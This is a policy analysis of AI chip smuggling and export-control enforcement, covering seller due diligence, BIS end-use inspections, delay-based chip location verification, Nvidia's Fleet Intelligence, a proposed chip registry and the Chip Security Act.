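Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3% of the world's stock of AI computing power, and its range corresponds to roughly 1% to 7%. The earlier screening example assumed a similar share of false orders, 2%, but that was before any checks, whereas the 3% describes chips that got past them. If sellers caught 70% of false orders and refused 5% of honest ones, about 9% of all orders would have to be false for 3% of accepted orders to be false.

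### Nvidia's due diligence in the autumn of 2026

*NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (Dent, 2026) reported on 2 October that US officials had highlighted gaps in Nvidia's due diligence over smuggling. In a June letter, members of the Senate Banking Committee had written that recent criminal cases raised "serious questions" about the company's compliance practices. Such cases are stronger evidence against Nvidia if it had seen the buyer's details than if only a server maker or distributor had them.

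Nvidia told Gerut that its due diligence had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers, and that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. Withholding support makes smuggled servers less valuable, but it does not help Nvidia recognise a buyer's false end-use claim before the sale.

Nvidia has also tightened its checks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* cites a Financial Times report that the company, under pressure from Washington, sent inspectors to customers, phoned them to check that their businesses were genuine, and cut its list of authorised buyers by more than half. Nvidia may have dropped some customers because they were too small to be worth inspecting, so the cut doesn't mean that half of the buyers were fronts. But a phone call takes little effort, and Nvidia could have made most of these calls before it first approved the customers.

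Some of the criticism concerns sales that the government could have checked itself. *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales* (Appel, 2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee said in November that Nvidia had sold at least 879,000 AI chips to companies linked to the Chinese military, with the Commerce Department's approval. Depending on the chips, these sales may have supplied as much computing power as smuggling did. The smuggling estimates do not include them, and a buyer's link to the military does not show that it lied about how it would use the chips.

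The number of known cases may also depend on politics. In December, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* quoted a source saying that cases "died inside Commerce", and reported that the department's investigators had turned to the FBI. A letter from senators, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cites reports that the Megaspeed investigation changed after Nvidia contacted Commerce officials. If these accounts are right, the authorities knew of more smuggling than has been made public, and a count based on indictments will be too low.

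### Why leakage does not give a detection rate

The detection rate in Epoch AI's model is the share of successful smuggling that journalists or the authorities later discover. The rate for sellers is different:

detection rate = false orders refused ÷ (false orders refused + false orders filled)

Smuggling estimates help show how many chips leaked, but nobody has published how many chips were in the false orders that sellers refused. Both numbers are needed to work out the share that sellers caught. Suppose that 660,000 H100-equivalents leaked. Sellers would have caught 10% if they had refused false orders for another 73,000, and 70% if they had refused orders for 1.54 million. The few refusals on record include two Thai orders that Tommy Shad English allegedly placed, which were for several thousand chips at most.

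Comparing two companies by how many false orders they let through can be just as misleading. One might receive 100 false orders and stop 70, while another receives 40 and stops 10. Both let 30 through, although the first stops 70% and the second only 25%. A company known for strict checks may also deter dishonest buyers from asking for a quote. It would then have few refusals to report, as would a company that never checks its buyers.

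Repeated attempts also complicate the detection rate. If a buyer fails with two sellers and succeeds with a third, sellers have detected two of its three false orders, or 67%, but the buyer still gets its servers. A government trying to limit China's computing power cares mostly about whether the buyer succeeds, while a seller defending its record would rather measure detection by the order.

Some chips leaked for reasons other than a supplier's failure to detect an outside buyer's lie. Supermicro accounts for half of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, and prosecutors say the company's managers helped prepare the false claims. Other buyers may have been honest when they ordered and resold the chips later, when prices in China rose.

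Sellers hold most of the missing data. The Semiconductor Industry Association has published a list of extra measures that some chip companies have taken, such as verifying addresses and auditing distributors' sales data. But Grunewald and Fist note that the list does not name the companies or say which measures each has adopted. A more useful survey would ask each exporter how many orders it has questioned, how many it has refused and why, and how many of the refused buyers later proved honest.

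BIS could collect these answers confidentially and match refused buyers across companies, so that a buyer refused by three companies would be counted once. Licence applications under the November 2026 rule will provide part of the record, but they will not include buyers that sellers turn away before applying for a licence.

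## Checks after delivery

A false order that the seller misses can still be detected after delivery, because the servers should be running in a particular building. An inspector can count them there, and a computer elsewhere can test whether the chips are in the area. Neither method relies only on the buyer's paperwork, but BIS inspects very few shipments and the remote test is new.

### How a government inspection works

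BIS calls its inspections end-use checks, and nearly all of them happen after the goods ship. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers checks related to Russia and Belarus, describes the procedure. A specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments, then asks the exporter for the invoice, the product description and, if possible, pictures. BIS notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An export control officer, usually from an American embassy or consulate, visits the site to see whether the goods are there and being used as declared, and brings back evidence. A supervisor decides the final rating.

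For AI servers, the officer can compare the serial numbers on the machines with those in the exporter's records. Serial number stickers are weak evidence, since the brokers in the Supermicro case allegedly moved them onto dummy servers. But Nvidia data centre chips report their serial numbers electronically when running, so the officer can have the machines switched on and read them.

Advance notice weakens a check because it gives a dishonest company time to prepare. Delay is also a weakness, because smugglers can move servers out of a warehouse in days. The auditors heard from one specialist who chose among transactions up to 12 months old and another who went back as far as five years.

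The supervisor chooses one of three ratings: favourable, unfavourable or unverified. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, for example because the company refused access or could not be found. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, 544 (80%) were favourable, 38 (6%) unfavourable and 94 (14%) unverified. One unverified company had ignored BIS's request and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to receive the goods. A shell company that vanished with a shipment of AI servers might get the same rating, so the 6% probably understates the share of these buyers that had made false claims.

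BIS looks for suspicious shipments, so these figures are not a rate for all exports. The favourable ratings are also less reliable than they appear, because 111 of the 157 checks the auditors reviewed lacked supporting records in BIS's case system. For seven of them, the specialists could not find any documents, not even the report of the visit.

The State Department's checks on arms exports have unfavourable results more often than the Commerce Department's checks on dual-use goods. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a little under a third of the cases the State Department closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable, compared with 19% in 2006. The two departments choose their cases differently, so the gap between them does not show that arms buyers lie more often than buyers of dual-use goods.

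### How much BIS can inspect

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. Only 54 of them took place before BIS decided on a licence. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, or roughly 560 for each pre-licence check. The low number of these checks has mattered more since November 2026, when BIS began requiring licences for most AI chip shipments to five high-risk countries. Unless BIS makes many more pre-licence visits, its licensing officers will have to judge most of those buyers from documents.

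BIS has not always completed or acted on the checks it planned. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that BIS selected 642 of 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check between fiscal 2020 and 2024. Ninety-nine of the 642 checks stayed open for months or years, including 23 that officers had never carried out. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, BIS had not put the Chinese parties on its watch list. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, because BIS's system can't alert anyone to an overdue check. BIS accepted the audit's recommendations.

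Inspectors also need the host country's cooperation. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024) quotes a BIS official who said that China had allowed no checks for more than two years before October 2022. BIS then announced that it could move a company to the Entity List if a check did not happen within 60 days, and it completed more than 130 checks in China over the next year. The threat worked on companies that wanted to keep buying American goods, but a shell company that has already passed on its servers has much less to lose.

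Aarne and Grunewald counted only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia. BIS's entire budget was about $191 million in fiscal 2025, not much more than the $170 million server order that Tommy Shad English allegedly placed. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, whose work CyberScoop cites, complains of "chronic underresourcing" and notes that one shipment of advanced chips cost more than BIS spends on enforcement in a year. BIS says it is hiring many more enforcement staff in 2026.

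AI servers are easier to inspect than most controlled goods because so many of them are in one place. A single visit to a 10-megawatt data centre could cover about 1,000 servers. But Aarne and Grunewald recommend 70 inspections a month for every million chips, or 840 a year, which is 46% of the checks BIS made across all products in fiscal 2025. To do that many, BIS would have to assign a large share of its new staff to AI chips or rely on private auditors.

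### Inspections by the supplier

Suppliers can carry out some checks after delivery themselves. Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would continue checking customers' sites to make sure its products were still where they were allowed to be. It knows which chips it sold, and its engineers should recognise a machine that could not work. It can also withhold future chips from a customer that will not cooperate, as it did with Megaspeed after inspectors felt unwelcome near some of the boxes.

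A supplier cannot legally enter a foreign data centre without the customer's consent, and it may lose a large account if it finds something wrong. It could reduce the access problem by writing a right of inspection into the sales contract, including the right to arrive at short notice and choose which machines to switch on. A server maker that sells through a reseller would need the reseller to put the same clause in its contract with the final buyer.

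### How a chip can prove roughly where it is

Location verification uses the time that a message takes to travel. The basic method has five steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret cryptographic key and keeps a matching public key, which can check the chip's signatures but cannot create them.
2. A server at a known place, often called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
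3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. Because the number is new each time, an old recording of a reply will not do.
5. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The last step uses the formula

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km in total, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. It is usually much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the chip takes time to sign. A very cautious verifier could instead use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, which widens the limit to 1,500 km.

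Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the buyer has declared a data centre just across the border in Malaysia. A 10-millisecond reply rules out China on either assumption about speed, because Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. Ruling out China is harder for a data centre in Thailand. Bangkok is only about 830 km from the southern edge of Yunnan province, so a landmark there would have to receive a reply within about 8 milliseconds to rule out China, assuming the signal travels at the speed of light in fibre. Replies to several landmarks can narrow the area further, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

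Congestion or an indirect cable route can delay the reply from a chip that is where its owner says it is, so a slow reply does not prove that the chip is in China. The test can therefore confirm a permitted location much more firmly than a forbidden one. The test also depends on the chip's key staying secret and on the landmark being trustworthy. If the reply is too slow, the sensible next step is to repeat the test and then send an inspector.

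### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional service to help data centre operators keep their chips running well. Wccftech reported that Nvidia had confirmed the software could indicate the country where a chip was operating. As Tom's Hardware pointed out at the time, the tool may do little against smugglers, who can decline to install it.

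The service works through a small program on the server. Nvidia says the program sends data about the chips to an online service, which keeps an inventory, watches for faults and uses cryptography to check the chips' integrity. The integrity check could help an inspector detect dummies, since an empty box cannot produce a valid signature. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system combines data from the server with communication delays to assess whether chips are at an authorised site.

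Nvidia announced in November that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for "neoclouds" (young cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had earlier described reports that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners.

The new requirement would cover a company like Megaspeed, but it would do less about one like Hao Global, which told Lenovo that the chips were for an American user. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips so far, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed reportedly bought.

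Jensen Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had deployed the technology "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", according to Mollman. Nvidia has not published how many diverted chips it has found this way, or how often it has wrongly suspected an honest customer. There is also little evidence from outside the company. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, mentions a demonstration of delay-based verification on H100s. This is good evidence that the method can work on existing chips without new hardware, but not that it will catch smugglers across thousands of ordinary networks.

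BIS could test Fleet Intelligence much as GAO tested sellers. With the owners' consent, it could move a few hundred chips to another country without telling the staff who watch the data, then record how many they noticed and how long it took. It could publish the result without revealing how the system works.

### A registry of chips and owners

Researchers have also proposed a registry that would list every advanced chip by serial number, with its current owner and location. The manufacturer would make the first entry, and each later owner would have to record any sale. The last registered owner would have to account for a missing chip, which would give honest owners a strong reason to report resales.

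Sellers and resellers already hold much of this information, but in separate files. A common registry could show that one buyer had ordered from five suppliers, or that a company with a small office owned 2,000 servers. If restricted racks turned up in China, as they recently did, investigators could look up the serial numbers and start with the last known owner. Inspectors could also pick chips at random from the registry and ask to see them.

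A buyer that lied on an end-user statement could record the same false address in the registry, so a registry would work best alongside visits or location tests to check its entries.

If every registered chip had to report monthly, any that did not would be worth investigating, though many would have an innocent reason. Suppose that 3% of chips have left their declared sites and none of those report, while 10% of the rest do not report because their owners have unplugged them or keep them disconnected from outside networks. Only about 24% of the chips that did not report would be away from their declared sites, which is enough to justify a visit but not a penalty.

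### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of verification. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the original bill would have given exporters 180 days to equip advanced chips with location verification. It would also have required them to tell the Commerce Department if a chip was diverted, showed signs of tampering or turned up somewhere other than the place named on its licence.

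Later versions of the bill gave companies more time and more choice of method. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed regular on-site audits, timed signals through a trusted landmark server, or certification by a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips. The Commerce Department could also approve other methods. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2025) published that August set a one-year deadline and still required licence holders to notify the government.

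The certification option would save large American cloud companies much work. But a company headquartered in the United States can have foreign owners, as the Chinese-owned buyers in California did, so the Commerce Department would need to check who controls a company before accepting its certificate.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examines the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The bill keeps the one-year deadline and requires a mechanism that permits "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, as far as practicable. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill asks only for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or unannounced. The criticism is fair, because the Supermicro indictment describes what a customer can allegedly do with advance notice of an audit. The Commerce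 Department could fix this in its regulations without Congress changing the bill.

As of 4 December 2026, the bill was close to passing but not yet law. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), posted by Senator Banks's office in July, reproduced a report that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would include this bill and two other chip bills. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, has now signalled his support. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and says the combined text could appear within days. That text may differ from earlier versions in its wording on location and reporting. If the one-year deadline survives and the president signs the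 bill this month, companies might not have to comply until December 2027.

### Objections to tracking chips

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandate's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him the mandate was feasible. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's decision two weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence about feasibility than either statement. The method's ability to catch smugglers still seems untested.

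Security is a more serious concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that mandatory location features would create new vulnerabilities in chips that the United States and its allies depend on. Nvidia made a related argument in August 2025. It rejected kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, and said there was no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

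Supporters reply that the bill involves neither. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as requiring them, so a manufacturer could still add one. The clause also doesn't fully answer the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, because even a harmless location feature adds code that an attacker could study. That risk looks manageable if the code is open to inspection and can only sign a reply. Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence as an open-source project, so customers' engineers can check it for faults.

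A timed reply discloses less than the end-user statement, in which the buyer has already named the site. It reveals only the chip's identity and its approximate distance from a landmark. Fleet Intelligence collects more, including data on power use. Nvidia could use that data to infer how busy a cloud company's machines are, which the company may not want its supplier to know. The government could make only the reporting of identity and location compulsory.

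Foreign customers might still distrust American chips that report to an American company and buy from someone else, but there is little evidence yet of how many would. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Illinois computer company with a hub in Malaysia. He was willing to promise Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approved, and worried more about the extra compliance work under the November rule and about "vilifying an entire region". He is one seller, with a financial interest in approvals. Perlo (2026), in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, reports that a group of companies that track shipments of sensitive technology backs the bill, but they have a financial interest too.

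Some honest owners, such as defence laboratories, keep their computers off outside networks. A rule that treated every disconnected chip as smuggled would be unworkable for them. The versions of the bill that accept on-site audits avoid this problem, but each check costs more.

### Where a chip is and who is using it

All of these methods are much better at exposing a false destination than a false user or use. The table applies to cases where the inspectors are honest and the equipment works.

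| Check | Is the chip at the declared site? | Who is using it, and for what? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visit by an inspector | Yes, if the inspector matches serial numbers on running machines | Only if the inspector also examines contracts and access records |
| Timed, signed reply | Confirms a region, sometimes only a country | No evidence |
| Fleet Intelligence | Indicates the country | Shows how hard the chip is working, but not for whom |
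| Registry | Gives the last declared location | Names the owner, but not the tenants |

Location checks could have exposed as false Hao Global's claim that its first order was for an American user, because a courier flew those chips to Hong Kong. They would have found nothing wrong with the chips in Jakarta that Shanghai-based INF Tech rented. As location checks improve, more Chinese developers may rent chips abroad under another company's name instead of smuggling them. The checks could then detect less diversion even if the number of false end-use claims stayed the same.

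An inspector who visits to count servers could also ask for the data centre's contracts, payment records and login records on the same day and compare them. If one local tenant has supposedly rented 95 servers, it should have staff who can describe the work and a bank account from which it pays the rent. Even then, the tenant may be acting for someone else. The records also give little evidence of what the servers are used for, because a military project may use the same software as a civilian one.
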